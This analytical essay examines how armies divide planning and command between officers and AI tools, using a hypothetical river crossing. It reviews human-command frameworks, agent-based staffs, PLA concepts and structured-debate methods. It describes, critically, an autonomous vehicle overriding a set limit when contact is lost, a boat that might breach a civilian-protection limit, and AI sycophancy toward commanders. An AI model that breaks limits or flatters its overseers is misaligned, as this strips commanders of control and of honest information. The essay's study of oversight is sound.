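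Suppose the brigade used SYNTHComm to run traffic over a two-lane bridge. Overnight the software makes 400 decisions about which vehicle goes next. An officer needs 90 seconds to review each one, so reviewing them all would take ten hours. If only five decisions pass the threshold for review, for example because they close a lane or change the order in which battalions cross, reviewing them takes seven and a half minutes. The complaint about speed is therefore a strong argument against requiring approval for every decision, but only a weak one against a few well-chosen checkpoints.

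At noon the commander gave tanks priority over supply trucks, assuming that both lanes would stay open and the trucks would wait at most twenty minutes. At two in the morning a shell closes one lane. The trucks will now wait three hours, and the leading battalion is short of ammunition. Under the May design, the software keeps applying the noon weights, which now produce a result the commander never wanted. Under the April design, it pauses for the commander's approval, but if it presents only the next change to the queue, the commander may approve that change without noticing the larger problem.

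A better checkpoint would be triggered when the assumption fails. When the second lane closes, the software would alert the commander that the priorities depended on two lanes and let the commander change them. This keeps most of the speed and brings the commander back in for the important choice. It only works if someone wrote the assumption down and the software can detect that it has failed.

### The machine as a subordinate

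Mission command already gives commanders a way to direct subordinates who are out of reach. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two Australian universities and RAND Australia, proposes extending this approach to machines. The paper responds to "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate about autonomous weapons. That standard requires a trained operator who understands what the system is doing and can intervene in time.

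They have two main objections to that standard. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam. It also seems odd to them to buy an autonomous machine and then supervise its every move. Under their alternative, the commander keeps authority over what the mission is for and how much risk is acceptable, and the machine decides how to carry it out within limits that testers have certified. The machine can also split its task and delegate parts to other machines.

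They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences keep the helicopters away. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast and exposed one, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

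On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3%, so it carries on and sends a short report. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall intent was to save the soldier and stay hidden. Contact returns partway through, and the commander approves the detour.

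The vehicle clearly did the right thing in this case. The detour takes two minutes and 48 seconds, which is 48 seconds over the 5% limit for a 40-minute journey, and nobody would want a soldier to bleed to death over that difference. But the commander approved the detour only after the vehicle had chosen it, and approval is easy because the story ends well. If the detour had led into an ambush, an investigator might describe the same behaviour as a machine ignoring its orders when it lost contact.

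Human subordinates also exceed their orders sometimes, and mission command encourages it when the situation calls for it. Armies can allow this because they have trained the officer for years and the officer has to answer for the decision afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the usual principles of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines. They substitute "functional confidence", which a commander gains by seeing the machine perform reliably. That might be enough for route-finding, but it is a less convincing basis for letting a machine decide when a limit no longer applies, because such cases are unusual and the commander will have seen the machine handle few of them.

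Hepworth and colleagues also revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles suit armed robots. Bunker gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They upgrade all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They rely partly on the evacuation story, which can't be evidence because they wrote the vehicle's success into it. They also cite recent progress in AI, which is a fair point because a machine that can turn a spoken order into a route with limits is much more plausible now than it was in 2020.

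They acknowledge that soldiers may read too much into a machine's behaviour. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour a familiar beacon. The platoon might decide that the vehicle has a favourite human and treat it like a military dog. Soldiers who think a machine is loyal might well misjudge what it will do when it loses contact.

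### Orders signed in advance

The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, who uses it for a stricter arrangement. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, a document in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do during a period when nobody can intervene. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

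Most of the work happens before anyone signs the directive. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people with operational experience to run the system through many simulated situations. They slow the simulation down for fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people can think through each decision, and speed it up for slow ones, such as a submarine drone on a long patrol, so that people don't lose attention. The directive describes the system and the terrain and weather it can handle. It lists the authorised missions, the legal rules, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is responsible for each function. It also covers safety procedures, how to recover damaged machines and which records to keep.

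Once the link is lost, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and acts within them. It logs its actions and transmits the log when contact returns. Unlike the vehicle in the evacuation story, it can't depart from the authorised actions.

Advance care directives, the medical precedent, have helped some patients, but Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and no conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. This problem is probably worse in war, because an enemy tries to create situations that planners didn't foresee. Devitt's partial answer is that machines, unlike patients, can have a narrow job. For example, a directive for robots searching a collapsed mine is easier to write than one for a battle.

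The medical comparison also gives a test of whether upstream authority is real. A patient's consent counts for little if the doctor left out important facts. Devitt argues that, similarly, a commander given partial information to suit somebody's agenda hasn't freely agreed to what the machine will do. Neither has a commander who approves a planning tool's default weights without seeing them.

Devitt also expects writing directives to suit officers who are patient, attentive to detail and willing to spend many hours in simulation, while battle calls for quick decisions under pressure. An army might therefore have one commander write the directive and another fight alongside the machines it governs. Devitt suggests that the senior of the two should understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility.

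The river crossing shows how the two versions of meaningful human command differ. Suppose the brigade sends uncrewed boats across to supply its leading company with ammunition until the bridge opens. The commander states that purpose and adds two limits. A boat may land up to 500 metres from the planned spot, and it may not use the village quay, where civilians are sheltering. When a boat is halfway across, jamming cuts the link, and the boat's sensors detect machine-gun fire at the landing spot. The nearest safe beach is 700 metres downstream, and the quay is 300 metres away.

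A boat that behaved like the evacuation vehicle would probably go to the beach, which is 200 metres beyond a limit but serves the purpose. Most commanders would be pleased. But if the beach were under fire too, the same reasoning could take the boat to the quay, because nothing in the story distinguishes limits that may be broken from limits that may not. A boat under Devitt's kind of directive would turn back unless the planners had foreseen the problem, and the company would go without ammunition.

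An obvious fix is to mark each limit as fixed or flexible before the boats leave. The commander can do this well at noon, because the reason for keeping ammunition boats away from sheltering civilians doesn't depend on where the machine guns turn out to be, though the choice of beach does. Upstream authority works much better for limits that should hold whatever happens than for choices that depend on how the night goes. For those choices, somebody has to accept either a machine with some freedom or a machine that sometimes fails to help.

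### Judging the team instead of the model

Whichever arrangement an army picks, it needs a way to tell whether the work is divided well. The usual approach is to test how reliable the software is. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that reliability is the wrong test for planning tools. It makes sense for software that identifies vehicles, because someone can eventually check what the vehicle was. A plan is harder to judge by its result, because the best available plan can fail, and a poor one can succeed through luck or a correlation that happened to hold.

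Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data usually makes easier to find, while a mystery has no objectively correct answer. Counting the trucks across the river is a puzzle, but working out what the enemy will do next is closer to a mystery, especially if the enemy commander hasn't decided yet.

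For mysteries, Pfaff would judge "cognitive fit", meaning how well the whole team of people, software, data and procedures suits its situation. The first of its three parts, representational fit, is whether the team detects the relevant facts and presents them clearly without overloading anyone. At the river, one check would be whether the map distinguishes banks that engineers tested this morning from those shown only in an old survey. The second, inferential fit, is whether the team's explanations are plausible and suited to the context. An officer might ask what, apart from past cases, makes the software classify the trucks' movement as a withdrawal.

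Adaptive fit concerns whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback then changes the team's understanding of the situation. If the trucks turn round, the software should revise its estimate and the officers should reconsider why they believed it. When a plan fails, a normal staff changes its methods, but Pfaff wants a team with good adaptive fit to ask whether it had the right goal as well.

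In this approach, commanders keep adjusting the division of authority. They decide which functions to delegate and which judgements to retain, check the results in each decision cycle, and look for signs that the team's understanding no longer matches the battlefield. Pfaff also warns that a very reliable model can make the team worse, because people stop paying attention to it and lose skills they will need when it fails.

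This seems the right thing to evaluate, but it is hard to measure. Pfaff argues that a plan's outcome is a poor guide to its quality, but adaptation depends on feedback, much of which comes from outcomes. If the crossing fails, the team may not know whether the cause was bad reasoning or bad luck. Pfaff compares military judgement to a predator that only has to catch enough prey to survive, but a predator gets many attempts, while a brigade may cross only one defended river in a war.

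A partial solution is to score the smaller predictions inside the plan. The software might estimate that the northern bridge will take 50 minutes to build, that the first company will meet two machine guns and that the enemy reserve will arrive at six. The staff can check each estimate within hours, whatever happens to the crossing as a whole. If they kept such records over several exercises, they would have some evidence of fit, but they would still know little about how the team handles a situation unlike any in those exercises.

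### A smaller staff built around agents

An army that judges people and machines as a whole team might also redesign that team. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that armies still organise their headquarters much as Napoleon did, with separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. Writing in Defense One (2025), Jensen calls this structure a trap because headquarters keep adding people to handle increasingly complex problems. The report proposes three replacements built around AI agents.

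The Networked Staff keeps the traditional sections but shrinks each one to a few people working with an agent. The intelligence team and its agent predict what the enemy might do. That prediction goes straight to the artillery agent, which works out where to aim and checks the plan against ammunition stocks. People review the agents' conclusions before the commander sees them. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that human review could slow everything down and that the design is vulnerable to broken links between agents.

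In the Relational Staff, several clusters of agents each act as a complete staff and run through an entire planning cycle in seconds. The commander might ask one cluster for a defence that channels the enemy into artillery fire, ask another for an early attack that disrupts the enemy's preparations, and choose between them. Clusters can also attack each other's plans, which adds structured challenge. This design needs fewer people than the Networked Staff and relies most on the commander. A commander without enough experience and judgement will struggle to ask the right questions, and few staff officers remain to ask them instead.

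The Adaptive Staff is organized around the work rather than around staff sections. A small human team develops a plan with a planning agent, drawing on doctrine and history. Operations agents then adjust the plan to current readiness, supplies and the enemy's likely approach. In the report's example, the commander wants to defend along a ridgeline and a river, and the options change as those conditions change. The model has two feedback loops, one between people and agents and one among the agents. The commander still decides, but the loop among agents can run many times while the staff reads one version of the plan, so the officers may struggle to explain why today's version differs from last night's.

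Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the Adaptive Staff performed best and held up best under attack, but the evidence for this is weak. They held three workshops with experienced officers to develop and test the ideas, but the preference for the Adaptive Staff came from asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to assess each design against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air bombardment, and a landing. Language models were therefore judging how well staffs built around language models would work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. The exercise also seems unable to support the report's finding that smaller staffs "consistently" produced more viable options faster than traditional ones.

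According to *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's own summary of the work, the Pentagon's AI office supported it, and Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at Scale AI, whose volunteers built Hermes. These ties don't make the designs wrong, and the authors themselves call for years of experiments that test rival staff designs against each other.

Under their proposal, people take over when communications fail. This may be its weakest part, because the case for the new staff is that it needs far fewer people. If a logistics section has gone from twelve officers to two, those two would have to rebuild the supply plan by hand when the network fails, probably while under attack, using skills they rarely practise. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend backup communications and better training, and Jensen wants stress tests against cyberattack and jamming. An army that adopted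 the design would also need to decide how many people to keep for such failures, which would reduce the savings.

### Chinese versions of the division

The American proposals mostly assume an army that wants to delegate decisions to junior leaders. Chinese authors divide the work in similar ways within a more centralised system. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a research review that also covers medicine and self-driving cars, distinguishes three modes. People lead when a task is open-ended and very uncertain, machines lead when uncertainty is lower, and the two work together as equals when their strengths complement each other.

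At the river, people would lead in choosing the site and the software in running the traffic, and the two might jointly estimate when the enemy's reserve will arrive. But uncertainty can change without warning. Running traffic is routine until a shell closes a lane, and then somebody has to notice that the task belongs in a different mode. Li and colleagues list dynamic task allocation among the unsolved research problems.

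*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), endorsed a simpler model on 31 December 2024, in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. *PLA Daily*'s reasons were that AI lacks self-awareness, works within predefined limits and can't take responsibility. Under this model, machines may analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders make the final decisions.

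The slogan oversimplifies the arrangement. A machine that analyses the data and suggests what to do is already taking part in the planning, so the real division is between recommending and deciding. American decision-support systems rely on the same division and have the same weakness. A newspaper article also isn't doctrine, and it reveals little about what units do in practice. The PLA is certainly interested in machine recommendations. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of thousands of PLA requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, found that it wants to buy decision-support systems.

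In *Command Confrontation*, Elsa Kania (2025), an American specialist on the Chinese military, describes a force with strong reasons to want such tools. Leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) began in 2015 to complain of "five incapables": some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. The PLA responded with more realistic exercises and education. It has also tested AI decision aids in war games, including War Skull, from its National University of Defense Technology, and its researchers have proposed command systems with several AI agents.

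Central control adds to the appeal, because a headquarters that wants to direct events from above must absorb a great deal of information, and software could help with that. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that Chinese theorists expect human-machine collaboration to greatly improve centralised decision-making. There may also be a political motive. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption continues among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. This is a forecast by outside analysts, and the same analysis lists political risk, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data as obstacles.

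The features that make AI attractive to such a force also make it risky. An officer who can't judge a situation will have trouble judging a machine's account of it. Kania notes that language models' errors are often hard to detect without careful checking, and that Chinese military writers worry about a "cocoon" effect, in which algorithms feed a commander more and more of the same kind of information. The South China Morning Post also reports a warning in *PLA Daily* about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong. In any hierarchy where subordinates hesitate to contradict their commander, a machine that also agrees makes the commander even less likely to hear bad news. A mistake can also spread further when a single headquarters makes more of the decisions.

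Observers disagree about how centralised the PLA is. Kania's dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, says the prevailing view among foreign scholars and American military observers is that party control will keep Chinese command rigid. Kania thinks this underrates how much has changed. She describes a PLA that combines unified command at the top with efforts to train front-line officers to use their initiative, in a balance that varies with the level and the mission. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* similarly finds that front-line commanders must adapt to actual conditions, and expects regulations to define when they may decide on the spot. If the regulations do so, the PLA will face the same question as Western armies about whether software helps those officers decide or decides for them.

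### The five approaches side by side

The frameworks largely agree that people should set the goals. They differ much more about what should happen when the communications link fails, and several are vague about it.

| Framework | Who sets the goals | Who can override the machine | What happens when communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized Command and Control | Commanders, within logic that engineers write | Field supervisors, and commanders at checkpoints | Encoded limits still apply, but there is no clear substitute for the missing supervisor |
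| Meaningful Human Command | The commander, through intent and limits | The commander, while the link lasts | Hepworth and colleagues' machine may exceed a limit to serve the intent; Devitt's stays within a signed directive |
| Cognitive fit | The commander, though the team may question the goal | Commanders and staff, who choose which judgements to keep | No fixed rule; the team reassesses whether its tools still suit the situation |
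| Redesigned staff | The commander, with a small staff | The commander and staff | People take over the agents' work |
| Chinese concepts | Human commanders, under central direction | Human commanders, who make the final decision | Redundant networks reduce the risk, and front-line officers have some authority to adapt |

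## Dialectical frameworks: making people and machines challenge each other

Dialectical frameworks try to expose mistaken assumptions that officers and their software may share. Such assumptions can lead a brigade to follow a bad plan even when it has settled exactly who may overrule the software. The method began in business planning in the 1960s, and most of the evidence for it still comes from managers and students.

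### A plan and its opposite

R. O. Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969) argues that a planning method should expose the assumptions under a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and suggest better ones. Mason thought existing methods often failed to do this and proposed what researchers now call dialectical inquiry. Planners list the assumptions behind the recommended plan, reverse them, and build the best plan they can on the reversed list. Advocates of the two plans then debate in front of the decision-makers, who settle on assumptions they can accept and plan from those.

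Suppose the brigade's staff recommends the northern site. That plan assumes the enemy's guns can't yet reach the bank, the engineers will finish the bridge in an hour and the enemy's reserve is six hours away. The counter-plan assumes the guns are in range, the bridge will take three hours and the reserve is close. On those assumptions the southern bend looks much better, despite its soft banks. The commander learns from the debate which three facts the choice depends on, though it may not show which plan is right. A drone could probably check one or two of those facts before dark.

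*A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* gives a mathematical version of the idea, which it associates with the German philosopher Hegel. Its central principle is that people understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it. The counter-plan therefore needs to be strong, because the staff will easily defeat a weak one and may then trust the original plan more than they should.

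Mason tried the method on a planning problem at the company RMK Abrasives and reported that it brought hidden assumptions to light. One case can show that much, but it can't show whether the managers decided better than they would have otherwise. *Assumptional Analysis* (1979) later turned the approach into a more systematic procedure, in which planners uncover the assumptions, work out what effect each one has, and challenge the important ones. Because the second step identifies which assumptions matter, the brigade's staff don't have to prepare a counter-plan for every one.

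Devil's advocacy is simpler than dialectical inquiry. Macmillan, in a textbook passage on group decisions, defines it as raising counterarguments, even insincere ones, to test a proposed idea. Dialectical inquiry goes further by proposing a different solution. A devil's advocate at the river would only argue against the northern site, which takes less time but may leave the commander with a discredited plan and no alternative. Dialectical inquiry would supply a counter-plan, but a plan built by reversing assumptions may not be one that anybody would want to carry out.

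### Evidence from managers and students

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus. Groups analysed a business case, and judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans. Groups that used either method made better decisions than the consensus groups, but their members were less satisfied.

In a follow-up with middle managers whose companies were promoting them quickly, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) again found that structured conflict led to better decisions, and found no difference between its two forms. With structured conflict, the managers reconsidered their own assumptions more often but were less willing to accept their group's decision. That reluctance could be a serious problem in a headquarters whose officers must carry out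 the plan wholeheartedly.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations than their best single member had. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than even the average of their members. The comparison with the best member may be the most useful result for an army, because the realistic alternative to a staff debate is often to let the most able officer decide.

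These findings all depend on the judges' opinion of a plan that nobody carried out. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) therefore repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game. Sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus or no set method. The dialectical inquiry groups invested the most in factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term thinking. Participants preferred the conflict methods to consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result, and found the debates exhilarating.

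The game removed the judges, but it isn't clear that its results measured the quality of decisions, because a company can invest too much and the paper does not report which groups made the most money. Only two groups of managers used each method. The disagreement over satisfaction still suggests that people's dislike of structured conflict depends on the task.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed the 52 studies that followed Mason's and assessed Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the field. Case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. One possible reason is that the field cases involved real managers who could act on a counter-plan, whereas most experiments used students and had no leader. Another is that field cases seldom have a comparison group, so the method may get credit for work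 that good managers would have done anyway. Neither body of evidence fits an army staff well, because a staff has a leader, like the groups in the field cases, but works against a deadline, like the students.

Two other studies are relevant to debating with software. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), Fjermestad had scattered groups debate through computers and found that dialectical inquiry led to no better decisions than consensus. Arguing through text on a screen may be less effective than arguing in person. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (2015), Coulthart drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies to assess the techniques that American intelligence analysts use. The sampled studies gave moderate to strong support for devil's advocacy and suggested that conflict tends to improve analysis. Intelligence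 work is the closest of these settings to military planning, though none of the experiments tested a staff planning an operation.

### Red teaming at US Central Command

Armed forces have their own version of the method, called red teaming: the systematic challenging of a plan to find its biases, blind spots and weak assumptions. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders and planners should include red-team functions in the seven-step planning process, according to the Army War College's *Maximize Your Returns*, but practice differs.

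Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, describes how the practice rose and declined. The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq overestimated the Iraqi security forces and did not foresee that purging members of Saddam Hussein's party could feed an insurgency. In response, the U.S. Army founded a school in 2004 to teach planners to recognise bias and challenge assumptions, and within a decade many major American commands had adopted its methods. The school closed in 2021 without a designated successor. Many commands kept "red cells", which imitate the enemy, but disbanded the teams that examined their own side's reasoning.

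An army needs war games to test a plan against the enemy's moves and a red team to test the planners' assumptions. The northern crossing could succeed in every round of a war game and still fail in practice because the staff assumed that the river wouldn't rise overnight. No enemy move would reveal that mistake, since the officer who plays the enemy uses the same map and makes the same assumption about the river.

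In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command, which plans American operations in the Middle East. The command's plans for Afghanistan assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended, and its plans for Syria assumed that Bashar al-Assad's government would soon collapse. The red team argued that the Afghan forces might not be capable enough and that Assad might last longer than expected. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

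The planners acknowledged both possibilities but had no way to include them in the plans. Nobody could develop a formal contingency plan without an explicit order. Planners had no incentive to complicate work that was already complex, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to the decision-makers. Gerber concludes that dissent usually fails because there is no process for handling it, and rarely because the evidence is bad.

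This is one former member's account, and Gerber chose two warnings that events later supported. Gerber doesn't say how many challenges turned out to be wrong, so the account can't show how often a commander should have listened. But it is good evidence that a headquarters can have a competent critic, hear the criticism, agree that it is reasonable and carry on unchanged. Replacing the critic with software would not solve that problem.

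### Machine-made objections, evidence and disagreement

With software, a counter-plan that would once have taken a second team of officers a day might now take minutes. According to lessons for military planning teams published in War on the Rocks, language models are most obviously valuable in divergent thinking, when a team wants many different ideas before it narrows them down. Researchers have suggested several ways to use this ability, and the designs differ mainly in what the person has to do.

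The most direct approach is to make a language model the devil's advocate. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Chiang and colleagues in which a model debates with a group, arguing against either an AI recommendation or the majority's opinion. The choice of target matters because, if the brigade's officers already distrust the software, more objections to its recommendation will only confirm their view, and the staff's preferred option will go unchallenged.

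*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) divides the critic's job into four roles: questioning the user's starting beliefs, rebutting the arguments, offering alternatives and looking for fallacies. In an invented example, a child wants a new smartphone because all the child's friends have one. ChatGPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all four roles, but Llama 3.1 used only two. The models are old and the example is only a demonstration, but an army would need to watch for the same fault. If the software silently skips the role that offers alternatives, the staff may assume that no good alternative exists.

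In Tim Miller's proposed "evaluative AI", the person forms a hypothesis and the software supplies evidence for and against it, along with the trade-offs between options, without recommending an answer. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which software gives an answer and then explains it. At the river, the intelligence officer might suspect that the forty trucks are withdrawing. The software would report that they are heading away from the river and that their fuel depot has closed, but also that no artillery has moved with them. The officer would then have to decide whether the trucks are withdrawing.

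The limited evidence on this approach comes from civilian tasks. Reicherts and colleagues describe a text classification experiment in which Ma and colleagues compared direct recommendations, a balanced list of evidence, and evidence against the user's preferred answer. Each had advantages and disadvantages. In an aviation study by Zhang and colleagues, pilots accepted continuous support for their own reasoning more readily than recommendations, and over-relied on it less often. They decided faster when they had both the support and the recommendations.

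Reicherts and colleagues ran an experiment with 21 people, who chose investment funds for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked participants to write out their reasoning first, then returned the text with its feedback inserted in bold. People made slightly better choices with the second assistant and felt that it fitted their thinking better. The assistant that recommended funds gave them more new ideas for less effort, and participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred.

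With so few people, the slight improvement is weak evidence. The trade-off between effort and new ideas seems more likely to hold in other settings. Asking officers to write down their reasoning before they see any machine advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. But if nobody on the staff has thought of a feint, feedback on their existing reasoning may never lead them to one.

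Deliberation sits between these approaches. In another design by Ma and colleagues, the person and the AI each give a view, then discuss only the points on which they differ until the person makes a final decision. Musi and colleagues report that this kind of deliberation improved the accuracy of graduate admissions decisions, where the choice was simply yes or no. For the crossing, an officer and the software could each rate the three sites on ground, enemy fire and building time. If they differ only on whether the southern bank is firm, they can discuss just that, and perhaps the officer can send an engineer to check.

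That makes deliberation quick, but it misses errors that the officer and the software share. If the officer wrongly believes that the reserve is six hours away, and the software uses the same figure, the subject never comes up. Mason's method would have caught the error, because the planners reverse the important assumptions whether or not anyone disputes them. A staff could combine the two methods by discussing every disagreement and also reversing the two or three shared assumptions that matter most.

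### Comparing where machine-written plans fail

Planners at US Forces Japan used language models less formally, and on real work, as Denzel (2026) describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters, which must keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. The team worked mostly on classified networks, with the Claude Sonnet model in the Maven Smart System, and also tried other models through a service called Ask Sage.

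The planners asked the models to define the command's roles, missions and functions. Every answer was defensible and grouped the tasks sensibly, but each failed somewhere, usually because it favoured one role and subordinated another. Since new versions took almost no effort to produce, the planners generated several, looked for where each one failed, and asked why. They concluded that the mistake was trying to fit the mission into a single frame. They recommended three separate roles to the commander, each with its own missions and functions, instead of the best of the machine's answers.

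The same method would work on a smaller scale at the river. The staff might ask for four crossing plans, each with a different priority, and then note what would make each one fail. Suppose the first fails if the guns are in range and the second if the banks are soft, but all four fail if the engineers lose a single bridging vehicle. The commander then knows, without anyone having to decide which plan is best, that the bridging vehicles matter more than the choice of site.

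Denzel is more worried that software makes balanced plans easy to produce. A plan that gives weight to every objective looks complete, and officers may brief it before anyone has decided which objective should take priority when they conflict. A model can also force an unusual mission into standard doctrine so smoothly that the commander never notices the poor fit. Denzel therefore wants staffs to present each machine-written frame with an analysis of where it fails, in a form that others can audit.

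Denzel argues that campaigns succeed by favouring some objectives over others, yet the headquarters in Japan ended up with three roles side by side. Denzel answers that the commander can now set priorities within each role, which seems reasonable except when two roles need the same aircraft on the same day. The account also comes from a participant and has no comparison with a team that worked without models. It is still valuable as one of the few descriptions of working planners who used machine output by looking for its flaws.

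### Keeping score of the argument

In a long debate, people lose track of which objections and replies still stand. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI, represents the debate as a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which, then calculates which arguments still stand.

Suppose an old road bridge stands north of the crossing sites. Argument A is to use the north bridge. Argument B attacks A, because the imagery of the bridge is three weeks old. Argument C attacks B, because drone imagery from this morning shows the bridge intact.

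A standard procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects everything that an accepted argument attacks, and repeats until nothing changes. Nothing attacks C, so the procedure accepts it and rejects B, which C attacks. B was the only argument attacking A, so the procedure then accepts A. Without C, it would accept B and reject A. The commander can therefore see at a glance that the case for the bridge depends entirely on this morning's drone flight.

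Now suppose a sergeant adds argument D, that the drone filmed a different bridge. The drone operator replies with argument E, that the coordinates match the north bridge. D and E contradict each other, so each attacks the other.

| Arguments in play | Status of C | Status of B | Status of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Not yet raised | Accepted | Rejected |
| A, B and C | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
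| A, B, C and D | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| A, B, C, D and E | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The last row is arguably the most helpful. It shows that the brigade doesn't yet have grounds to use the bridge or to rule it out, and that checking which bridge the drone filmed would settle the matter.

Some systems also give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. In one simple version, for an argument with a single attacker:

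final strength = starting strength × (1 − attacker's final strength)

If A starts at 0.8, B at 0.6 and C at 0.9, then B falls to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and A ends at 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75. Without C, A would end at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. I invented these figures. Somebody on a real staff would have to choose them, which raises the same problem as choosing weights in a decision matrix. The version without numbers at least avoids false precision.

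*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining this with language models. A language model would read the reports and propose arguments and attacks, and a separate program with fixed rules would work out which arguments stand. Each argument would link to the passage it came from. In the paper's medical example, the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician adds that the patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe, and the program recalculates, which may reverse the recommendation.

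The separation is the best feature of the design, because fluent writing has no effect on how the program judges the arguments. But Vasileiou and colleagues have not tested their vision in an experiment, and they say that existing prototypes work only in constrained settings. They also cite research in which language models did well on separate steps of preparing an argument but worse when each step relied on the output of the one before. If the model misreads "intact" in the drone report, every later step will carry the error, even if its logic is valid.

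The procedure also tests A only against the objections on the list, and accepts A if it survives them all. If nobody asks whether the bridge can carry a tank, the procedure can accept A even when the bridge is too weak. Formal argumentation therefore helps a staff handle the objections it has, but somebody still needs to think of them.

### What can go wrong, and the proposed remedies

The most common complaint about all of these methods is that they take time. Vasileiou and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments takes longer than working alone. Gerber replies that a flaw does far less harm if it is found in the briefing room than on the battlefield, where it can mean casualties and months of adjustment. This is convincing for the plans Central Command makes over months, but less so for a brigade that must cross tonight, since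 a delay may let the enemy's reserve arrive.

One remedy is to use some of the time that software saves for debate. In an account from the Modern War Institute, three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division report that AI tools helped their staff produce three complete orders in about 23 hours each during a training rotation. They valued the time this left for conceptual work more than the speed. The U.S. Army expects a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to subordinate units. If a brigade has 72 hours before a crossing, its headquarters can use 24 of them, so an order that takes 23 hours leaves one for debate. An hour is enough to reverse two or three critical assumptions, but not to build a full rival plan by hand.

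The managers that Schweiger and colleagues studied made faster and better decisions as they gained experience with the methods. Time may not be the main obstacle anyway. Coulthart surveyed 80 American intelligence analysts and found no statistically significant link between time pressure and their use of structured techniques, though a survey of that size could miss a modest effect.

Staged dissent is weaker than real disagreement. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already want. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this tendency with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option from the start, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more to prevent the one-sided search for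 information than devil's advocacy did.

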